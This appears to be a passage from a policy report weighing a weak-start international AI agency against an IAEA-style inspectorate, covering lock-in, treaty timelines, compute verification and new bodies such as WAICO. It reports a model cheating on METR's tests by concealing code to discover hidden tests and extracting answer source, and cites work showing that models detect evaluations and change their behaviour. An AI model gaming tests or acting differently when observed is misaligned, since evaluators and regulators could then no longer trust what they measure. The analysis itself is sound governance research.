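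Drift is a particular danger for an AI agency because the technology changes while the rules stay the same, so the agency may lose strength while keeping the same formal powers. For example, if a weak agency requires reports on training runs above a fixed amount of computation, the algorithmic progress that worries Scher and colleagues will make the rule miss more models every year. A government that wants a weaker agency doesn't need to repeal the rule and only has to block updates to it.

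### Why early choices become expensive to change

Lock-in is the tendency of an early institutional choice to become hard to change. The standard account is Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes continuing more attractive than switching to another path.

Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The early draws have a large effect. The chance that the first three are all red is:

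1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The urn then holds four red balls and one black one, so the next draw is red with probability 80%, and the final share of red will also average 80%. Three reds in a row matter far less later on. If the urn already holds fifty of each colour, they raise the share of red only to 53 out of 103, or 51%.

Four features of technologies produce this pattern, according to the economist Brian Arthur, and Pierson argues that institutions share them. An AI agency that began by collecting reports might become fixed in that role as follows:

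1. Set-up costs. Governments pay for offices, databases and reporting forms, which would be of little use to an inspectorate.
2. Learning. The staff become good at analysing reports, and the agency hires more analysts instead of engineers who can examine a data centre.
3. Coordination. Companies and national regulators build their own procedures around the agency's forms, so any change disturbs all of them.
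4. Expectations. Governments that assume the agency will only ever collect reports send their ablest people and their money elsewhere, and the assumption comes true.

Pierson thinks the effect is often stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with poor products loses its customers, but a poor international agency seldom has a competitor. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on the American pension system's long-term finances because they would be someone else's problem in 2010. A government that strengthened an AI agency would face complaints from its own companies now, while a later government would enjoy much of the benefit.

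Pierson cites sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations as evidence that organisations last. Each had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that share for single-sex associations. At the time of the study, 26 were still above that level, including 10 of the 40 founded before 1900. These figures show that large organisations often survive for a long time, but not that their powers stay the same.

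Supporters of a weak start can use much of Pierson's argument. Set-up costs and learning are also reasons to extend an existing agency instead of founding a new one. Governments extended an existing agency when they gave the IAEA its tasks under the NPT.

The first task matters mainly for how well it prepares the agency for the later one. Checking declared uranium at a few reactors is good practice for checking it at many, but collecting voluntary reports or promoting AI in poorer countries teaches an agency very little about entering a data centre. Founders who expect to add inspection later therefore have a good reason to include a small amount of it at the start, even if only at volunteers' sites.

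Pierson doesn't claim that all politics works this way, and he points out that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He considers that a modest example, because the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that writers now apply the idea to almost any process in which they can find or claim increasing returns. An agency that stays weak is not necessarily locked in, since its members may still want it weak.

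Another argument against lock-in is that institutions can change in jumps. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) attributes long periods of inertia to the political and analytical work that reform requires, which a government will do only if it expects others to do it at the same time. An institution drifts until governments come to expect reform on the same date. Governments then bargain seriously and may change it fundamentally.

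On this view, a review conference with a fixed date is useful even if its rules commit governments to nothing, because every government knows when the others will be ready to negotiate. The Board's review of the 1961 safeguards rules worked this way, although it came just as the Soviet Union changed its policy. A staged start uses the same idea and adds a commitment. A date alone is not enough, as the unfinished talks on the Biological Weapons Convention show.

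### How many governments can block a change

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people or bodies that must agree before a change can happen. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept.

Suppose that each state whose consent is necessary has a 90% chance of agreeing to give an AI agency inspection powers, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them agree is:

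- with 2 states: 0.9² = 81%
- with 5 states: 0.9⁵ = 59%
- with 44 states, the number that must ratify the nuclear test ban: 0.9⁴⁴ = about 1%

If the treaty needed any 30 of the 44, roughly two-thirds, it would almost certainly take effect. The amendment threshold can therefore matter more than how popular the change is.

Real governments don't decide independently. They may follow an ally, or hold out for a concession once everyone else has agreed. A low threshold could also let an agreement take effect without the states that host frontier developers, and such an agreement would restrict very little.

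Strict amendment rules may also persuade states to join. Pierson notes that such obstacles allow cooperation that would otherwise be impossible, because members know that others can't easily change the bargain. In his account of Terry Moe's work, politicians who fear that their opponents will soon be in power deliberately create structures "that even they cannot control". Strict rules make an agency's powers hard to reduce as well as hard to expand, which favours a strong start whenever governments are willing to accept one, since that willingness may not last.

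A founding treaty can set different thresholds for different changes. In a staged start, members would need a large majority to stop a scheduled increase in powers, so veto players would have to act to prevent growth instead of just refusing to allow it. The difficulty would then be getting them to sign the treaty.

### A body that lets governments say the problem is handled

The most serious objection to a weak agency is that it would make a strong one less likely. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), a study of global forest politics, Radoslav Dimitrov found that governments sometimes deliberately create "decoy" institutions, whose function is to prevent governance. He thinks these arise partly from a good norm. Governments feel obliged to stay involved in environmental cooperation even when talks have failed, so they create hollow bodies instead of walking away.

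An episode of the Ecopolitics Podcast with Dimitrov as its guest opens by describing how governments use empty institutions to deflect demands for action. They point to the institution and say, "We don't need anything else." The pressure fades, and inaction gains a kind of legitimacy. Dimitrov adds that empty institutions also make people sceptical of global governance in general. A failed AI agency could therefore make governments less willing to create a better one.

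This argument assumes that public pressure is limited and that a strong treaty was possible before the weak body absorbed that pressure. Both are hard to show. Governments that create a decoy do so because they don't want binding rules, and they might have refused a treaty anyway. In that case the weak body results from their reluctance, and abolishing it would not produce a stronger one.

The evidence from treaties is mixed on whether a weak initial agreement prevents a stronger one later. The IAEA's existence did not stop governments from negotiating the NPT, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

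### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much depends on this last argument. Suppose that a weak AI agency opens in year 1, and that in each later year it has a 1 in 15 chance of gaining inspection powers. Its chance of having them by year *t* is:

1 − (14/15)^(*t* − 1)

Governments could also try to negotiate a strong treaty, which takes four years and has a 20% chance of success. If the negotiation fails, there is no second attempt.

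| Chance that inspection exists | By year 3 | By year 5 | By year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agency only | 13% | 24% | 62% |
| Strong treaty only | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Both, if neither affects the other | 13% | 39% | 70% |

To get the figure for both by year 5, multiply the two chances of failure and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.76 × 0.80) = 39%

If the two attempts are independent, governments should clearly pursue both. The dispute is about whether the weak agency lowers the treaty's chance of success. Call the reduced chance *s*, and call the weak agency's own chance of gaining inspection powers *w*. Founding the weak agency does more harm than good when *s* falls below:

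1 − 0.80 ÷ (1 − *w*)

By year 5, *w* is 24% and the formula gives a negative probability, which is impossible, so the ranking never flips. Even if the weak agency eliminates any chance of a treaty, the chance of inspection is still 24%, compared with 20% for the treaty alone. The treaty alone could come out ahead only at the end of year 4, when *w* is 19%, and only if the weak agency cut the treaty's chance from 20% to less than 2%.

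The weak agency's advantage depends on the other two figures. If the treaty on its own had a 40% chance, the weak agency would lower the chance of inspection by year 5 if it cut the treaty's chance to below 21%, roughly half. The result also depends on the 1 in 15 figure. The next table keeps the treaty's original chance at 20% and gives the chance of inspection by year 5 when governments pursue both the treaty and the weak agency.

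| Weak agency's yearly chance of gaining inspection | Treaty's chance stays at 20% | Treaty's chance falls to 10% | Treaty's chance falls to 0 | Weak agency does harm if the treaty's chance falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 39% | 32% | 24% | Never |
| 1 in 30 | 30% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 1 in 69 | 25% | 15% | 6% | 15% |

If the yearly chance is 1 in 69, a modest loss of momentum makes the weak agency a mistake, at least for anyone who needs inspection by year 5. If the weak agency rules out a treaty altogether, it becomes the worse choice once its yearly chance falls below about 1 in 18, which is close to 1 in 15.

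The figure of 1 in 15 is very uncertain because it comes from a single case, the IAEA's wait of about fifteen years. A wait that long would be unsurprising with any yearly chance between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 4, so the weak agency's chance of success by year 5 could be anything from under 1% to 65%. The figure is also probably too high, because people chose the IAEA as their example because it grew. Adding the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors after 54 years, gives one success in 69 years, the rate used in the last row.

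A constant yearly chance is also a questionable assumption. The IAEA's prospects were poor until 1963 and then improved quickly, for reasons outside the agency. With lock-in, the chances would instead be best early on. If the chance starts at 1 in 15 and shrinks by a fifth every year, the weak agency has an 18% chance of inspection by year 5 and only 28% by year 15, compared with 62% by year 15 if the yearly chance stays constant.

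## Measurements of speed: AI progress, treaty-making and inspection methods

Critics of the IAEA model say AI moves too fast for an agency to start weak and gain inspection powers gradually. Testing that claim requires estimates of how fast AI is progressing, how long treaties take to make, and how quickly engineers can develop inspection methods. Inspection methods matter because even an agency with full legal powers can't enforce a rule that nobody knows how to check.

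### The length of task an AI can complete

The most quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do each one, and then has a model attempt them. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% "time horizon". If a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, 50% of two-hour tasks and 15% of twelve-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes, because the horizon measures how long the work takes people.

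METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole series of models since 2019, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In one year, the horizon would grow about threefold at seven months per doubling, eightfold at four months and seventeenfold at 89 days.

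AI progress has already overtaken some forecasts. In early 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

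But 16 hours is about as far as the test can measure. METR regards measurements of longer horizons as unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models complete almost all of them. The test therefore can't show whether horizons are still doubling every four months. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing.

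Cheating makes the horizon still harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model concealed code in its draft answers to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the title of METR's newest update that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

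### Fast and slow forecasts

METR staff also examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast its research was going. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

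That estimate changed some forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather use only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

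There are good reasons to treat these dates with caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to automating a programmer's job. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That report was the biggest single reason for their new dates, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders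 can't check the estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

If progress turned out to be much slower, a weak agency might have time to grow. In a hypothetical slow case, AI that can do nearly every desk job has an even chance of arriving by 2050, compared with the AI Futures Project's date of 2027.

If a world leader gave a speech like Eisenhower's at the end of 2026, and every later step took as long as it did for the IAEA, an AI agency would open in August 2030 and its first general inspection agreement would take effect in early 2045. Both dates are far too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. In the slow case, the agency would finish gaining its powers about five years before 2050, but AI that can do nearly every job could well arrive earlier than 2050. AI might also gain dangerous abilities,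 such as helping to build biological weapons, well before it can do nearly every job.

Internal company data give some support to a slower forecast than the AI Futures Project's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore reach 50% only on tasks of a few hours at most, a fraction of the length on METR's chart. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records show that benchmark trends exaggerate badly.

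His claim about the level is better supported than his claim about the rate of growth. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had done in March on tasks half as long (23%). So at these fairly low success rates, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam reports much slower growth between June and October at a success rate of 80%, which matters more for work that nobody checks.

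### How long governments take

The table converts the dates of some earlier agreements into doublings of the time horizon, at four months each and at seven.

| Interval | Months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to the adoption of two accident conventions, 1986 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| NPT in force to first safeguards agreement under it, 1970–1972 | 23 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
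| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987 | 30 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| "Atoms for Peace" speech to IAEA Statute in force, 1953–1957 | 44 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| IAEA's finding against Iraq to Additional Protocol, 1991–1997 | 70 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| IAEA Statute to first comprehensive agreement in force, 1957–1972 | 174 | 43.6 | 24.9 |

The quickest agreements followed the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The IAEA's General Conference adopted two conventions within five months, according to an essay published by Middle Temple, a society of English barristers. One requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how states request and provide emergency help. The notification convention needed only three states' consent to take effect and was in force by the end of October 1986.

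This episode supports the case for a weak start. The IAEA's members already met regularly, and the agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had texts to build on. An AI agency that had drafted rules for reporting incidents could move just as quickly after a serious one.

Still, the conventions required states only to share information and organise help, and gave the IAEA no right to inspect reactors. In the table, agreements that let inspectors in took between 23 and 174 months. The 23-month case was fast because the NPT had already settled the principle and the IAEA already had inspectors. The table leaves out negotiations that never finished, such as those on verifying the ban on biological weapons, so it makes governments look quicker than they are.

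### Why a doubled score is not a doubled danger

In the time it took to found the IAEA, the best horizon would double eleven times under one credible doubling time and six times under another. Starting from 16 hours, eleven doublings would give 16 × 2¹¹, or about 33,000 hours, which is roughly sixteen years of full-time work. Six doublings would give about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work. The choice of doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of 32.

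After 43.6 doublings, the horizon would be about 24 billion years of continuous work, longer than the universe has existed. Such an absurd extrapolation is no guide to the world of 2040, so the number of doublings in the IAEA's fifteen years is not a serious argument against an agency gaining powers gradually.

Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the score, because it often depends on thresholds. If planning a particular weapon would take an expert 200 hours, doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two would hardly make it more dangerous in this respect, but doubling it from 150 hours to 300 might let it do the whole job. The same score can also mean different things to different users. A hospital can't rely on a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can try again without being caught has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵).

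The time horizon does not measure access to the model, defences against misuse or the physical materials an attacker needs, all of which also matter. Critics would do better to ask when AI will gain particular dangerous abilities and whether inspectors will be able to detect work on them by then.

### How much time a slowdown could buy

Forecasts of rapid progress usually assume that nobody intervenes. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that other developers would probably catch up in a couple of years, and that only a worldwide agreement could delay progress by decades.

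Judging by how long past treaties took, a six-month pause would be about long enough to negotiate something like the Chernobyl conventions. Two years would be enough to write inspection rules if a treaty and an agency already existed, but governments took almost four years to set up the IAEA. A short pause is therefore much more useful to governments that have prepared for it.

A long worldwide halt would give an agency ample time to grow, but governments would need verification from the start to trust the halt. So a halt alone doesn't make it safe to start with a weak agency and strengthen it over time. The most plausible way to combine the two is for the leading developers to slow down voluntarily while governments negotiate. That slowdown would last only as long as each developer believed its rivals were also holding back.

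### What inspectors could check now

Many checks need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI chips and sorts them into four groups: ready to use, needing some engineering, needing research, and speculative. The ready-to-use group includes physical inspection of data centres, cloud companies' billing records, measurements of electricity use and analysis of trade in chips. The ratings are Ansari's own judgment of published work.

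Inspectors could use such records much as the IAEA uses uranium accounts. Suppose a company declares that 10,000 H100 chips spent 30 days on a single training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that run would take only 2.3 days, and 30 days would be enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, but inefficiency could hardly explain the difference, and the company would have to say what else the chips had been doing.

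Electricity use is good evidence of large sites but poor evidence of small ones. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. A cluster of 16, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, needs only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as weather simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

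Software that sorts computing jobs by type recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 large jobs are undeclared training runs, and that the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 499 other jobs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. Inspectors would still have only 518 jobs to examine instead of 10,000.

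Verifying a chip's location would take some engineering but should be cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. These checks could show that an exported chip had not left the region where its buyer promised to keep it, but not what the chip was computing.

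### What would escape them

Developers can split up a training run. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training run, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could be divided into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at that level, so slightly smaller pieces would fall below it. Cloud companies hosting different pieces would each see only a fragment unless they shared records. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, connected by ordinary internet links. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier AI, but Ansari warns that if it does, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

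Better algorithms leave even less to inspect, because a researcher can discover one with little equipment and send it anywhere. They also make smaller clusters dangerous, which worries Scher and colleagues.

Testing the finished model is an imperfect remedy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Uranium, by contrast, weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. An AI agency with full rights to examine a model could therefore still fail to learn what it can do. This limits strong and weak agencies alike, and it is a reason to inspect training as well as test models.

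### Which tools are nearly ready

Two studies published in 2026 reach different conclusions about readiness, partly because they ask different questions. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She considers how technically hard each would be, whether it needs several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

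- She rates a public database of open information about AI as highly feasible. The IAEA's own version gathers news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check and correct the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
- Voluntary reports by developers, beyond what the law requires, get a medium rating. Companies already publish some safety information with new models, but they decide how much to reveal.
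- Confidential lists of all the hardware in each data centre get a low rating. They would require an official body with the power to demand them, and no such body exists.

Companies know what equipment they own, so hardware lists have a low rating because no one has the authority to require them. This method will not mature until governments create an agency.

Ansari's study puts six methods at the core of a treaty between many countries. Inspectors could visit sites now, and governments already control some chipmaking equipment. The other four need more research and engineering: meters on chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, sealed processors that record what a chip does, and switches that can disable it. Ansari thinks sealed processors need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A government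 could probably defeat the protection on a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but not on thousands.

He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such devices, and another four years for them to become common enough. The total is 5.5 to 8 years. Governments also have a limited period in which to require them, because it is only practical while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this period will end between about 2032 and 2036. Subtracting one from the other gives the latest date for starting work:

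| When governments lose their leverage over chipmaking | Latest start if development is fast (5.5 years) | Latest start if development is slow (8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Mid-2026 | 2024 |
| 2036 | Mid-2030 | 2028 |

An agency that took as long to found as the IAEA would open in August 2030. If it began the research only then, it would miss all four dates, though in the best case by a margin too small to mean much. The dates are rough because the development times and the end of the period are both estimates, but they are a more specific reason for haste than the doubling of a test score.

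### Whether to wait for better methods

Supporters of a weak start can argue that an agency has no use for powers it can't yet exercise. Ansari partly supports them, warning that laws that rely on nonexistent tools would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility. He advises governments to fund the research first, then build up from national rules to bilateral agreements to a multilateral treaty. He says nuclear governance grew in the same order, from American–Soviet agreements to the NPT. But the bilateral agreements that led to IAEA inspection were mostly between the United States and the countries it supplied.

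Immature inspection methods are a reason to delay only the rules that depend on them. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count chips and compare electricity use with a company's records, so an agency could have those rights from the first day. It would be premature to ban anything that only an on-chip meter could detect. The IAEA similarly practised at volunteers' reactors and at one American reprocessing plant while its staff were still improving the rules. But it could draw on decades of industrial experience in measuring uranium, and nobody has comparable experience with sealed processors on AI chips.

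These facts favour giving the agency a funded founding mandate to develop the missing methods by a deadline, rather than a general intention to add inspection later. Krawec recommends a smaller step, an international research initiative on verification, possibly within an existing organisation such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It could start without a new treaty, which would help in meeting Ansari's deadlines, but it could not require companies to provide hardware for testing. A preparatory commission like the one for the nuclear test ban could both research methods and obtain hardware for testing if its members agreed to offer test sites.

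A staged treaty could bring each method into use once it worked, but it would have to say who decides when a method works. If every member had to agree, a government that disliked inspection could delay a method by repeatedly asking for more trials. The treaty could instead let a technical panel certify a method, or set a start date that only a large majority could postpone.

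## Observation of the AI bodies created since 2023

Governments have founded AI bodies without waiting for better inspection methods. Since 2023 they have set up a network of testing institutes, a scientific panel and a regular conference at the United Nations, a Chinese-led organisation with 38 signatories, and a dialogue between the United States and China. All began weak, and none has gained the right to carry out inspections.

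### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI summit. The institutes can usually test a model before release only if its developer agrees. A year later, the institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to do research together, develop common testing methods, share guidance and help countries with less expertise take part.

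The network has carried out much of the first two phases of Belfield's plan. Members have tested the same models and compared their results, and in 2025 they did the same with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

But governments have since described the work more narrowly, dropping the word "safety" from the names of the British and American institutes and the international network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the network's present work, which is to find better ways to measure what models can do. Governments would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

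Such a network might have grown the way civil aviation oversight did. ICAO's voluntary assessments led to compulsory audits only after the United States began judging foreign regulators itself. No government puts similar pressure on AI developers through the network. China is also outside it and set up its own association of AI safety researchers in February 2025.

One member, the European Union, has acquired real powers, but through its own law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU and test the models itself. The EU's position resembles that of Euratom in the 1950s.

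### The United Nations decides against an agency, for now

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), considered an international AI agency and did not recommend one at that stage. The experts thought governments might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce rules if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They did not define how serious the risks would have to be or who would decide, so this condition, like Robinson's "trust" between the United States and China, is not a trigger.

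The General Assembly followed the experts' more modest advice. In August 2025 it adopted a resolution setting the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against, along with Paraguay.

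The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation, and wrote in August that no treaty was being discussed. The agency proposed by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries would give the UN a more ambitious proposal to discuss. The General Assembly is scheduled to meet on 15 December 2026, but its resolutions are recommendations, and an agency with inspectors would need a treaty.

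States discuss military AI in separate talks. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, discussions on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, and the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the closest thing so far to an agency that begins by promoting AI. China proposed it on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026), and 29 states signed the founding agreement less than a year later, on 16 July 2026. The IAEA took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to the signing of its Statute in 1956. Governments can evidently create a weak body quickly, at least when the states most likely to object don't take part.

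WAICO's first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38. No G7 country or EU member was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, so WAICO includes China, where DeepSeek is based, but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

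**What it may do.** Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap between richer and poorer countries, and addressing AI's risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- helping countries build up their own AI skills and capacity;
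- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encouraging joint research and open-source AI;
- promoting global governance of AI and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

WAICO's agreement does not give it verification powers. Its members would have to add them by changing the agreement or writing another one, whereas the IAEA's Statute already allowed general inspection when governments came to want it. Magliveras describes WAICO's rules for joining, withdrawing and paying, but no procedure for amending the agreement.

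Without a new treaty, WAICO might be able to test models that members volunteered, since its Council can create subsidiary bodies and its purposes include promoting safe AI. Magliveras thinks it could also adopt legally binding principles without one. But these provisions, however they are read, would not oblige a government to let inspectors into a data centre.

**Who decides.** The Council works by consensus, and if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. These are the fewest votes that could carry a decision if nobody abstains:

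| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could pass a decision if WAICO had 29 members, but a two-thirds majority of the 20 members present would take 14. He also warns that one vote could decide matters in a body of three, which is true if only two members attend and one abstains. Either way, no single government could block a WAICO decision, whereas one can in the talks on biological weapons. WAICO could therefore change its standards fairly easily.

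The body could start with only three members, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. States that ratify early can write the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations before others join. This resembles the small club that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, in which latecomers accept the founders' rules, but here the founders want cooperation and training instead of strict limits.

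China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

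Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as both the date of the Russian decree accepting the agreement and the date the agreement takes effect, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. The agreement needs a third ratification to take effect, and neither Russian report names a third state. If no third state had ratified it, WAICO held its first summit, in Beijing in November, before it legally existed.

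At that summit Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to AI models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Neither request would let WAICO check anything, and in the same month Iran was keeping IAEA inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites. A Russian deputy prime minister hopes membership will help sell Russian AI abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. These are ordinary reasons to join a promotional body, and developing countries joined the IAEA for similar ones.

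The IAEA made safeguards a condition of its projects, but according to Magliveras, WAICO's agreement sets no criteria for membership. WAICO's emphasis on open-source AI would also weaken any condition it added later, because a supplier cannot withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Conditions on computing power would be easier to enforce, since a supplier can cut off access.

At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and help for 30 states with a weather-warning system, according to LB.ua's *Китай просуває власну модель управління ШІ через нову міжнародну організацію* (2026). That report relies on Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which is hardly neutral about a body that Russia has joined. The training promise comes to about 1,000 places a year, or about 27 per country even if all of them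 went to the 37 other signatories.

WAICO's budget is not yet clear. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council has to set, using the Universal Postal Union's system of contribution classes. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept donations from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. AI companies could therefore help fund a body that coordinates AI standards. This conflict of interest would matter much more if WAICO ever gained inspectors.

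### What the main governments say

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The United States opposed a global body, as it had a year earlier, when the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". As a permanent member, the United States can veto any Council attempt to impose inspection.

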